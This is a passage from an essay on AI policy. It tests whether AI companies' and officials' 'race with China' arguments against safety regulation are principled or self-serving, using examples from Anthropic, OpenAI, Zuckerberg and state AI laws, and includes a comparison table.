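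### Telling a principle from an excuse

The behaviour of a company's leaders gives some evidence of whether they believe what they say about China. Leaders who think the danger is grave should accept limits that work against their own interests. Anthropic has accepted a few. It risked its Pentagon contract, and Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the company refuses to sell to businesses majority-owned from China, wherever they are based. OpenAI cancelled a release on safety grounds. However, Karpf notes that Amodei, despite his fears, has not delayed selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

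Policies meant to help America win the race also differ in whether they would affect China. Keeping advanced chips out of the country might slow its progress, but blocking a Californian law on safety testing could only speed up American companies, and probably not by much. California's SB 53 and a similar New York law mostly require the largest developers to disclose information, such as the document that sets out how their models should behave, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Even if a stricter rule used up 1 percent of American computing power, a nine-to-one advantage over China would fall only to about 8.9 to one.

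| Use of the race argument | What the speaker wanted | Would it hold China back? | Did it include a limit on the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition | No | No |
| Campaign against SB 1047, 2024 | No compulsory safety tests | No | No |
| OpenAI's proposals, March 2025 | Data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules | Mostly not | Hardly any |
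| Anthropic's *2028*, May 2026 | Export controls, action against copying, sales abroad | Probably | No |
| Amodei's essays, June to November 2026 | Compulsory tests, slower progress, export controls | The export controls probably would | Yes, though Anthropic already does some of what he wants to require |

These tests are useful for deciding how much independent evidence to demand before giving up a safeguard, but they don't settle whether a speaker is right about China.

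A principled argument should also say when it would stop applying. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead and said he did not want to stifle innovation. He could have said how large a lead would leave room for binding rules. Anthropic came closer by naming a target lead of 12 to 24 months. If American companies reach that target and then oppose regulation because the lead is too valuable to risk, it will be fair to conclude that China was never their main reason.
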